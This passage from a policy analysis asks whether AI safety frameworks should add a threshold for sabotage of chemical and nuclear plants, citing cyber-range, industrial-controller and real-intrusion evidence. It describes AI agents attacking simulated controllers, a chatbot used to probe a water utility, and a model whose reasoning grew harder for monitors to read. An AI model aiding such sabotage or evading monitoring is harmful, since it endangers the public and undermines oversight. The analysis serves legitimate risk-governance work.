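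Within its biological and chemical category, OpenAI also gives priority to biological evaluations, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model may therefore reach the chemical threshold because it did well on biology tests, which would at least trigger safeguards against chemical misuse. But if a model was poor at biology and good at process engineering, its biology results would not trigger those safeguards.

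The argument from priorities is a good reason to spend more on biology, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude sabotage while keeping chemical weapons. If developers left out every danger that cannot spread like a virus, they would have to drop chemical weapons as well. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, probably the most famous chemical attack by a terrorist group, killed fewer than 20 people, while the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

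A developer could reply that the death toll from Aum's sarin understates the danger, because the sarin was impure and a model might have helped the group make it properly. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to sabotage, since people who know little about a plant will usually do little damage to it and a model might help them do more.

Evidence that models help much more with making weapons than with sabotage would be a better reason than severity alone to treat the two differently.

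### Whether the danger is new

Meta has the clearest rules for deciding what belongs in a framework. To be included, a risk should meet all four of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** without general-purpose AI, the attackers in the scenario could not yet cause harm on that scale or at that cost.
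- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the catastrophic effects at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent them after the event.

OpenAI adapted the list of criteria in its Preparedness Framework partly from an earlier version of Meta's. The OpenAI list has a fifth criterion, "measurable", which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. It also gives 2021 as an example of the baseline for "net new", so that a danger can still count as new even if tools released since then already pose it.

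Sabotage of a large chemical store could easily meet most of these criteria. Past accidents show how a plant failure can cause mass casualties. Engineers already train on computer simulations of chemical processes, so a developer could build a scenario in one and measure a model's performance without endangering anyone. The gas released harms people within minutes. It is less certain that the harm would count as "catastrophic", because Meta gives no numerical threshold.

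A nuclear release is harder to place under the last criterion. Many of the deaths would come years later, and evacuation and medical treatment could prevent some of them. But contamination can keep people out of their homes for decades, and cleaning it up can be very expensive, as it has been in Japan.

Meta's "net new" criterion is the hardest to apply. People have sabotaged industrial plants for as long as such plants have existed, and the Triton malware reached a petrochemical plant's safety system years before chatbots could explain how one works. An experienced operator may already know how to cause a release. If the outcome is defined simply as "someone sabotages a chemical plant", AI is not necessary for it, so sabotage does not meet the criterion.

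However, Meta's wording ties the outcome to a particular scale, actor and cost. Its first chemical and biological outcome is the spread of *known* weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Governments have made some of these weapons for a century, so the outcome would be new only in who could make them. By the same reasoning, a toxic release by a small group with no process engineer would be net new if such a group could not cause one today.

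The answer therefore depends more on the attacker than on the type of attack. In case 1, the remote attack on a chemical plant, a state agency that can hire its own engineers probably gains nothing new, but a criminal gang that knows networks and not chemistry might. In case 3, a long-serving operator probably needs no help, but a newly hired cleaner at the same plant, who is also an insider, might. A developer that excluded sabotage because it is not a new threat would have to show that the less skilled attackers can already succeed without a model, which requires the same kind of evidence that an uplift study provides.

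Case 4, in which an AI agent itself causes a release, does not fit the criterion well. Ordinary automation has caused accidents for decades, so a release caused by a computer's mistake is not new, although an agent that deliberately worked against the plant's operators would be.

Critics of the criteria include thezvi, who objected that OpenAI covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, and called the general approach of defending only against moves one can describe in detail "doomed". A threat can fail the "plausible" and "measurable" tests merely because nobody has yet written a scenario or built a way to measure it. Both would be fairly easy to produce for sabotage of a chemical plant.

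thezvi also disliked the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement, though with a concession: if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. For chlorine this requirement works in favour of inclusion, since the gas acts before anyone can do much about it. Anthropic's proposed law, which looks for risks that are hard to reverse, gives the opposite result for the same gas because the danger soon passes. The difference comes from one word. Meta asks for harm that is instantaneous *or* irremediable.

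### Whether the plant's owner should deal with it

Another argument is that, however severe or new the danger is, plant operators and their regulators can reduce it more than any AI company can. A refusal by one company's chatbot protects only against people who depend on that chatbot, while a stronger tank or a better safety system also protects against saboteurs who use a rival's model, a stolen model or no model at all.

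Operators can sometimes remove the danger altogether, which no safeguard on a model could do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, DC, stopped keeping tank cars of chlorine and switched to a form of bleach that cannot drift over the city as a gas cloud.

OpenAI made a similar argument about persuasion when it removed that risk from the Preparedness Framework, saying that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In reply, thezvi agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion but said this "does not get OpenAI off the hook", since a sufficiently persuasive model could overwhelm whatever society had prepared.

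The reply also applies to plants, though for a different reason. Operators and regulators design protections against the attackers they expect. US rules for nuclear sites, for example, describe the attacker a power station must be able to withstand, including the skills and equipment that attacker might have. If a model gives ordinary people some of a process engineer's knowledge, those descriptions become out of date, and the people who wrote them may have no way of knowing. Unlike a plant manager, the developer can test the model before anyone else has it and see some of what users ask.

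Regulation also has gaps. The main US security programme for high-risk chemical sites lost its legal authority in July 2023. Even a regulator with full powers may need years to get old equipment replaced, whereas it can take a developer only days to change what a model will answer.

Developers also don't usually treat another party's responsibility as a reason to do nothing. Governments control the chemicals that go into nerve agents, and software companies fix their own vulnerabilities, yet OpenAI has thresholds for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some of those thresholds require the company to help the other party. OpenAI's guidelines include contributing to better defensive tools and policies when a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology and chemistry. A similar rule for plants could require a developer to warn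 regulators that its latest model is unusually good at explaining how safety systems fail, which would help operators meet the responsibility they have under this argument.

The case for leaving the matter to operators is most persuasive for the AI agent in case 4. The operator decides whether to install the agent, what it may control and whether an independent safety system can overrule it. But the operator still has to know what the agent is capable of. Under METR's example framework, a developer whose model could sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company should, before releasing it, collaborate with outside customers who would use it in critical infrastructure, possibly by testing the controls on the model together. A chemical company that bought such an agent would then learn about the risk from the developer before letting the agent control any equipment.

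## The view that it needs a threshold of its own

Facility sabotage takes skills that developers test in separate categories, if at all. That is a reason to give it its own threshold instead of leaving it to the cyber category or to plant operators. No one seems to have published a proposal for such a threshold, but several authors have made parts of the argument, mostly about nuclear sites or AI systems that help run industrial plants.

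### The published parts of the argument

Nuclear security experts come closest to the view that sabotage needs its own threshold. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, brought such experts together with AI developers for a series of workshops. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts consistently said the two most severe outcomes were theft of nuclear material usable in a bomb and sabotage of a nuclear facility that seriously harms people and the environment. The CBRN thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not cover such sabotage.

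In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) concluded from the workshops that the two communities had had little contact and that few people were expert in both fields. They warned that if either community writes risk scenarios alone, it may get the nuclear details wrong or misjudge what AI models can do. But they recommended regular informal contact between the two rather than a threshold. They also expected most of the work to fall to the nuclear security community, partly because anyone can disable the safeguards on a model whose weights are public.

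Koelemij (2026), in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, described a similar division at industrial plants. AI safety specialists study how a model behaves, cyber security specialists protect systems and data, and process safety engineers deal with dangerous conditions in the plant. Each group can do its job well and still miss how a failure passes from one area to the next. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, was writing about AI that helps to run a plant, not about people who misuse a chatbot. Assessing sabotage would still require the same three groups to cooperate.

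The argument also draws on risk management. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued that a developer should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should record the reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar standard to grade developers. One developer scored 0% on it for leaving out several risks, including chemical, nuclear and radiological ones, without explanation. By the same standard, a developer whose chemical threshold leaves out releases from plants should explain why.

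### The step that falls between two teams

Chemical evaluators test whether a model can help someone make and deliver a toxic agent, and cyber evaluators test whether it can help someone break into a network. An attacker who has broken into a chemical plant's network still needs to know how the process behaves and what its safety systems will do. A process engineer could test whether a model supplies that knowledge, but neither group of evaluators has an obvious reason to hire one.

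Outside researchers have begun to test parts of this step. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected AI agents to real industrial controllers that ran simulated processes. Each agent started with network access to a controller and had to push the process into a harmful state and keep it there. Agents built on five families of models succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts. In another 62, the agent affected the process but did not achieve the goal, so gaining some control over a process and doing lasting harm with it are partly separate skills.

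The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether those three had already crossed a developer's cyber threshold. Neither test belongs to a developer's framework, and a high score on either does not oblige anyone to add safeguards.

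An invented example shows how a model could stay below both thresholds and still matter. Suppose that an attack on a chemical plant has three steps, and that a small group has the following chances of completing each one if it has completed those before it:

| Step | Without the model | With the model | Who would test the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable plant | 50% | 70% | Probably no one |
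| Getting into its control network | 40% | 50% | Cyber evaluators |
| Turning that access into a release | 5% | 30% | Probably no one |
| Whole attack | 1% | 10.5% | No one |

The last row, the group's chance of causing a release, is the product of the three above it. The model raises that chance more than tenfold, yet it is too poor at synthesis to reach a chemical threshold. It also gives only modest help with known hacking methods, which OpenAI places in its lowest cyber tier, and it does badly enough on Meta's hacking puzzles for Meta to clear it.

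Most of that increase comes from the model's help with the release, which multiplies the group's chances by six. Its help with choosing a plant and getting in multiplies them by 1.75. A developer could therefore identify the danger by testing the model's process knowledge alone. Testing the whole attack matters more when a model helps a little with every step, since doubling the chance of success at each of three steps makes the attack eight times as likely to succeed. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged this kind of risk, in which capabilities interact, in its framework at the time but did not explicitly include it in its thresholds.

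The example's weak point is that it assumes a model that is good at process engineering, poor at chemistry and mediocre at hacking. Such models may be rare, because abilities in science and engineering tend to improve together. A model that could do a process engineer's job would probably also cross a chemical or cyber threshold, and so would already have safeguards of some kind.

### How nuclear security separated theft from sabotage

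Nuclear security also focused on the material at first. The main treaty on guarding civilian nuclear sites, which dates from 1979, was originally called the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. In 1999 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguished more clearly in its guidance between protection against theft and protection against sabotage. It also added a chapter on sabotage, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

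The treaty's members followed in 2005 with an amendment that added "and Nuclear Facilities" to its title. The UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009) defines sabotage as "any deliberate act directed against a nuclear facility or nuclear material" that could directly or indirectly endanger people or the environment "by exposure to radiation or release of radioactive substances". A site counts as a nuclear facility only if damage or interference "could lead to the release of significant amounts of radiation or radioactive material". Countries must criminalise both theft and sabotage, and must protect their sites against each as a separate aim.

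This definition covers both a remote attack on a nuclear site (case 2) and an insider who damages a reactor by hand, because it does not mention weapons or specify how the saboteur has to act. The act has to be deliberate, so the definition does not cover an AI agent that makes a mistake.

A second treaty from the same year, the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), defines a "device" as a nuclear explosive or something that scatters radioactive material or emits radiation, and defines "nuclear facility" separately. The treaty makes it a crime to use radioactive material or a device, or to use or damage a nuclear facility in a way that "releases or risks the release of radioactive material". The person must intend to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, or to coerce someone.

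This treaty names power stations separately, evidently because its drafters did not expect the word "device" to cover them. Developers who rely on a wide reading of "radiological weapon" take a risk that the drafters avoided. But the treaty covers devices and facilities in the same clause, so it is as much a precedent for adding sabotage to an existing CBRN threshold as for creating a new one.

The comparison has limits, because treaties set out what governments must guard and punish, while a threshold determines what a developer measures. At a plant, the distinction between theft and sabotage matters because guards have to stop thieves from removing material but keep saboteurs away from the systems that prevent a release. For AI models, the distinction is worth making only if it also leads to different tests. It would, because synthesis tests reveal little about a model's process knowledge.

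People who work on chemical and radiological defence also consider hazards other than weapons. European Security & Defence's *Doomsday or business as usual* (2024) points out that a terrorist attack and an industrial accident with toxic chemicals differ in intent and mechanism but not in the harm they do, and concludes that AI in industry is a CBRN safety issue. *AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Hazards* likewise counts toxic industrial chemicals as chemical hazards and accidents at nuclear power plants as nuclear hazards.

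### One threshold, redrafted

OpenAI's broad definition of CBRN risk already includes the release of materials, so the simplest remedy is to bring the release into the tiers as well. The tier for novices could change as follows:

- **Now:** the model can give novices meaningful help to "create known biological or chemical threats".
- **Redrafted:** the model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, or can give people who lack the necessary knowledge meaningful help to deliberately release toxic or radioactive material from a facility that holds it, by digital or physical means, in amounts that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses.

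The word "release" avoids the question of whether a saboteur has created anything. "Toxic or radioactive" covers nuclear sites as well, and "digital or physical" covers an insider who turns a valve by hand. OpenAI already uses the same numbers elsewhere in the framework.

"People who lack the necessary knowledge" replaces "novices" because saboteurs may be experts in something else. A skilled hacker may know no chemistry, and an operator with twenty years at the plant may not know how its safety system would respond to an attack. The new wording covers both if the model supplies the knowledge they lack. It does not cover an engineer who could already cause the release alone, because the model has added nothing.

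This wording would cover the remote attack on a chemical plant (case 1) and the insider or intruder whom a model advised (case 3), both of which are currently undetermined. It would also cover the remote attack on a nuclear site, which is currently not covered. OpenAI could leave out "or radioactive" while it continues its research on nuclear threats, and the wording would still cover the chemical cases.

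The redraft does not cover an AI agent that causes a release itself (case 4), because nobody receives any help in that case. A capability threshold may not suit that case anyway. Koelemij argues that the risk depends more on an AI system's authority, meaning what it can change in the plant, than on its capability. A very capable model that only gives advice can mislead an operator, but a weaker one that controls the process can cause an accident directly. Koelemij would keep shutdown logic and other independent protections out of the AI's reach. A developer could make this a condition of use without adding a tier.

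The new tier would also need a new test, such as an uplift study on a simulated plant. The study would need participants with hacking or plant experience as well as beginners, which would make it more expensive than a written test.

### Three smaller changes

A developer that doesn't want a new tier could write one scenario for several teams to share. Campos and colleagues recommend step-by-step risk models in which experts estimate the probability and severity of each step. In one of their examples, an expert panel decides which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. A panel of chemists, hackers and process engineers could do the same for a toxic release.

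Google could add such a scenario most easily, because its CBRN threshold already depends on reference scenarios. It could add one involving a plant without changing the text of its framework, but nobody outside the company would know. Campos and colleagues also suggest that developers state how much risk they will tolerate, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Outsiders would learn more from a published limit of this kind than from a secret scenario, though "damage" could mean anything from a broken pump to a disaster.

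A third remedy is a cyber tier defined by physical effects. A model would reach it by helping attackers push a simulated plant past its safe limits, however hard the break-in was. Zhou and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure something close to this. Cyber specialists could run most of the test, but the tier would not cover sabotage done by hand. Developers may also be reluctant to add another cyber tier when the existing ones are already hard to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging.

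The least demanding option is a watch list, on which a developer names facility sabotage as a risk to study but sets no threshold. Meta already treats nuclear and radiological risk this way. A watch list can include all four cases, even the AI agent, but it doesn't trigger any safeguards, and a risk can stay on it for years. A developer could reduce that problem by publishing a review date and stating what evidence would lead it to set a threshold.

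| Remedy | Cases it could cover | Triggers safeguards? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-based definition with a matching tier | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Needs a new test and may block legitimate engineers |
| Shared scenario | Whichever cases the scenario describes | Only if a threshold depends on it | Outsiders may never see it |
| Cyber tier defined by physical consequence | 1 and 2 | Yes | Leaves out sabotage by hand |
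| Watch list | All four | No | The risk can stay on the list indefinitely |

The shared scenario is a sensible first step for chemical plants. It would show with fairly little effort whether a model's help makes a large difference, and a developer could then decide whether to add the tier. A watch list is easier to justify for nuclear sites. Case Lackner and Kara write that attackers would probably need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities. Some experts they consulted were also unsure how much the newest models add, since older software can already sift through large amounts of data.

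### Engineers who need answers

A new threshold could make plants less safe if it led a developer to block questions that both process safety engineers and saboteurs ask. Koelemij notes that companies already use AI to analyse alarms, plan maintenance and support operators' decisions. An operator who asks what an alarm means while pressure is rising needs an answer quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a related problem for nuclear sites. Developers can identify some specialist knowledge in biology and chemistry that is dangerous in itself, but this is harder in nuclear security, where much of the danger comes from getting around a particular site's defences. The Forum suggests that it may be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening those defences than on AI capabilities. Part of its reasoning is that an attacker's main obstacle is access to high-quality nuclear material, but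 this applies only to theft. A saboteur still has to reach the plant's critical systems, so better physical and cyber security would help against both threats.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold could still answer general questions about valves and alarms, look for warning signs across a whole conversation, and give detailed help with defeating protections only to customers whose identity it has checked. Identity checks suit a large chemical company better than a small water works, which may have no process engineer to ask instead. Blocked questions are probably the most serious drawback of a new threshold, and a developer should measure how many ordinary engineering questions its safeguards block before turning them on.

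### Secrets and published scenarios

A detailed public account of how a model could help sabotage a plant might also help a saboteur. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* names attacks on facilities as a possible misuse of AI, but warns that publications in this area can create "information and attention hazards". A publication creates an attention hazard when it gives someone an idea, even if it contains no useful detail. The Forum therefore has experts review material before releasing it.

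The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes and policies for Congress, faced the same problem when it tested whether four chatbots would help plan attacks with homemade bombs and attacks on the power grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the office published its overall finding, that the chatbots had produced feasible plans, but redacted specific results. It shared its findings with the companies on request. A developer could also publish a threshold and keep the scenarios behind it private. The redrafted tier above would reveal little, since treaties and US regulations have named sabotage of nuclear sites as a danger for decades.

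Classified information is a bigger obstacle, at least for nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum says that AI developers can avoid the problem of secret weapons data by focusing on the security of facilities instead. But it later says that much of the critical information about that security is also sensitive or classified, which makes it hard to design tests and set meaningful thresholds. The second statement seems closer to the truth, because under the amended treaty on physical protection, governments are to keep confidential any information that could compromise a site's security.

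Governments can help developers get around this problem, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. In a similar project on sabotage, officials could check the test questions without showing the company any real site's plans. The Forum also wants to design nuclear evaluations that need no classified information.

### Where the list would stop

If sabotage of a chlorine store gets a threshold, people will ask for thresholds for other kinds of attack too. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, urged AI companies to give attacks with guns and explosives similar importance to CBRN threats. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and Brobst argues that poor technical skills and logistics, both of which AI can improve, are major causes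 of failed attacks.

A severity floor alone would not exclude such attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times OpenAI's floor. A large bomb could also meet the Frontier Model Forum's other criteria for what belongs in a framework, which resemble Meta's.

A release-based definition has a clearer limit because it covers only attacks that release toxic or radioactive material. It excludes a truck bomb in a city centre or an attack on a power line. It also adds no new kind of harm to OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, whose broad descriptions of CBRN risk already include a deliberate release from a plant.

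Scenarios shared by two risk categories could multiply much faster, since four categories make six pairs and each pair could produce dozens of scenarios. Campos and colleagues propose that developers look widely for risks and then prioritize the most severe and most probable scenarios. Whether sabotage of a chemical plant would rank near the top depends largely on how much a model's help would improve an attacker's chances.

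## Evidence on what AI models add to such attacks

The three views make different assumptions about whether a model's help makes a release from a plant more likely. If models add only hacking skill, the cyber thresholds are enough for remote attacks. If models add very little, frameworks need no new threshold. If models supply engineering knowledge that attackers lack, the existing categories don't cover that help.

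The evidence comes from hacking tests, experiments with industrial controllers, developers' own evaluations and investigations of real attacks, none of which directly measures the chance of a chemical or radioactive release.

### Cooling Tower and the other British ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, meaning industrial control systems and the equipment they run. A model solves a range only if it completes the whole attack.

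In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to solve The Last Ones but did not solve Cooling Tower. The institute cautioned that this failure does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower and six of ten at The Last Ones. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute doesn't say where the seven failed attempts at Cooling Tower stopped. If they stopped in the office network, the industrial part may be fairly easy for a model that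 reaches it, but if they stopped among the controllers, that part is a real obstacle.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real plant. The institute describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute does not say in either post whether Cooling Tower includes a safety instrumented system, or what physical effects a successful attack would have. A success therefore shows that a model can carry an attack through to industrial systems without human help, but not that it could get past a plant's protections and cause a release.

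The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder, but despite its name it simulates the office network of a fictional commercial research company rather than an industrial system. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | Setting | Model | Solved |
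|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial focus, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
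| Zero Energy | Company network, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks on Zero Energy were also cheap enough for a small group to afford easily. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

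Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and that no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or do real damage on a live network. However, the institute describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

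Turning the safeguards off was reasonable, because a threshold concerns what a model can do without them. But the result is stronger evidence about reaching a plant's office network than about what an attacker could do once inside the control system.

### Tests with industrial controllers

Several groups have tested models on the controllers themselves or on knowledge about them. In Zhou and colleagues' *PLCBench*, described earlier, AI agents did lasting harm in only 55% of the attempts in which they affected the simulated process. But these agents worked alone, and a hacker who asked a model for advice might do better or worse.

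*CritBench* (2026) has 81 tasks on digital electricity substations, ranging from exploring the equipment to changing the state of the physical process. Most exploration tasks are in the easier tiers and most manipulation tasks are in the harder ones, so its designers evidently expected manipulation to be harder. However, an attack on a substation causes a power cut, and knowing how a substation works is little help in sabotaging a chlorine tank.

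Planning is easier to test than execution because the test doesn't require building a plant. In the Frenos test mentioned earlier, three of the ten models planned attacks successfully about 90% of the time, but the other results are odd. According to Sabin, three models that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign model with public weights succeeded in 36.2% and the best American model with public weights in 5.2%.

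Some of the frontier models may have scored low because they refused to produce a plan. A low score may therefore reflect a model's safeguards more than its knowledge. The open-weight result is in some ways more worrying than the 90% figure, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they can download. Frenos also used a simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have improved the scores.

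Frenos's test shows that some models can put the steps of an industrial attack in a sensible order, but not that the steps would work at a plant, where equipment may behave differently from its documentation and operators are in the control room. The same caution applies to a report, covered by Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, which found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities and other industries use.

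SECURE is an older benchmark that more closely resembles an exam. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes its six sets of tasks on the security of industrial control systems, such as interpreting vulnerabilities and writing technical advice. Seven models, including GPT-4, differed widely in their scores. Those models are now far out of date. SECURE also tests the security of control systems rather than the behaviour of the process they control, so a model could score well without being able to identify which of a plant's valves matter.

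### What OpenAI tested

In August 2026, OpenAI warned, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. By September 3, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The published examples of Astra's abilities come from ordinary computing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, then built working exploits for them. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy result also supports the Critical rating, since devising an attack on a hardened network from a general goal is one of the two ways to qualify.

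These skills matter at a plant because engineers and operators use ordinary computers, often with ordinary operating systems. Someone who can break into those computers has a better chance of reaching the controllers. But tests on browsers and kernels don't cover the last part of the attack, which involves physical equipment such as safety valves. OpenAI's finding is therefore strong evidence that Astra can help with intrusion, but only weak evidence for or against its ability to help cause a release.

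### What the chemical tests ask instead

In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as a single category, but the headings for the tests that decide whether a model is High or Critical mention only "biological capabilities". This fits OpenAI's policy of using biology as an indicator for both fields. The card also has "additional informational assessments", which could include chemistry, and a section on biological and chemical threat modelling. Any scenario about a chemical plant would probably be in the threat modelling section.

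Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests chemistry separately, on models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chemical test measures what a model knows about hazardous chemicals, how well it reasons about them, and whether it refuses inappropriate requests. Unlike the biology tests, it does not measure whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had reached its "yellow" zone, which calls for stronger safeguards.

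The Shanghai test covers general chemistry, so it can't measure knowledge of a particular plant, such as how it contains a toxic gas or which alarms its operators have learned to ignore. That knowledge is more useful to a saboteur. A model that did well on the test might still help a saboteur recognise which tank is worth attacking, but the tank's label often shows this.

For case 4, in which an AI agent causes the release, the most relevant results are about obedience. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from OpenAI, has sections on whether Astra obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments. An agent that ignored a warning on a computer might also ignore one in a control room, so these tests are somewhat relevant to a disobedient agent, but less relevant to an agent that makes an honest mistake with a pressure reading. InfoQ also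 notes that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, which makes OpenAI's monitors a less dependable defence.

### How Triton failed

The best-known attack on a plant's safety system predates these models. In June 2017, the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the process, and nobody recognised the cause. After a second shutdown in August, investigators found Triton, malware written to interfere with those controllers.

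The attackers had far more resources than a typical criminal group. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, linked it in 2018 to a research institute owned by the Russian government, and in 2022 US prosecutors announced charges against one of the institute's employees. The malware communicated with the controllers in a language the manufacturer had not publicly documented, so its developers probably needed specialised equipment and a lot of time. FireEye later found that the group had spent almost a year inside a victim's networks before reaching the safety system.

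Even so, the attackers failed. The controllers detected a fault and shut down the process, as designed, and no toxic release followed. FireEye thought the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage.

In the Triton attack, a skilled group reached a plant's safety system and still did not cause a release, which is often cited as proof that industrial attacks are very hard. The mistake that exposed the attack seems to have been in the group's software, not in its understanding of the plant's chemistry. Current models are best at writing and debugging software, so a similar group might avoid that mistake today with a model's help. A cyber evaluation would measure that kind of help, which is a point in favour of the cyber view. The group would still need a safety controller to test the software on, which a model can't supply.

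Nobody knows whether the Triton attackers understood the process well enough to use control of the safety system to cause a release, because they never got that far. We therefore can't tell from Triton how much that knowledge matters.

It also isn't clear that a state would need a model's help. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* argues that leading states may already be able to attack the grid, and that fear of retaliation seems to hold them back more than lack of skill, so lowering the barriers for them has an unclear effect on risk. GovAI also suggests that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful basis for a threshold than a $100 billion one, because it seems easier to carry out. This argument applies at least as well to chemical plants, where a single release would usually do even less damage. Research should focus on attackers who could not have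 done what the Triton group did.

### Recent attacks with AI help

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that the models had written.

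According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side. It identified the server, rated it an important target and looked for a way in. An automated attempt to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

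Here a model did give the attacker new knowledge, though it was basic. Claude's help resembled choosing a suitable plant, the first step in the previous section's hypothetical example. That help led an attacker who had been after data to try to get into a water utility's control systems.

Dragos concluded that current models don't provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but do make those systems more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network. They also cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. This is the best evidence for scepticism about what AI adds to sabotage, because it comes from people who examined an actual attack. Its main weakness is that the intrusion ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and months before the release of Astra. The attackers also never got past a password, so the case doesn't show whether the model could have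 helped with the industrial process behind it.

By August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies had issued an advisory about unidentified hackers targeting Siemens controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The hackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies called this "an active threat" and warned that attacks on poorly protected controllers could cause safety incidents.

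The advisory describes reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, but no release. It shows that attackers now use models to write tools for industrial equipment, which goes a step beyond what Dragos saw in Mexico. In the same week, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported a spree of attacks on US water systems and said groups linked to Iran were suspected. After breaking into a utility's computers, an attacker would still have to do much more to release chlorine from its tanks.

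### Does hacking skill predict a release?

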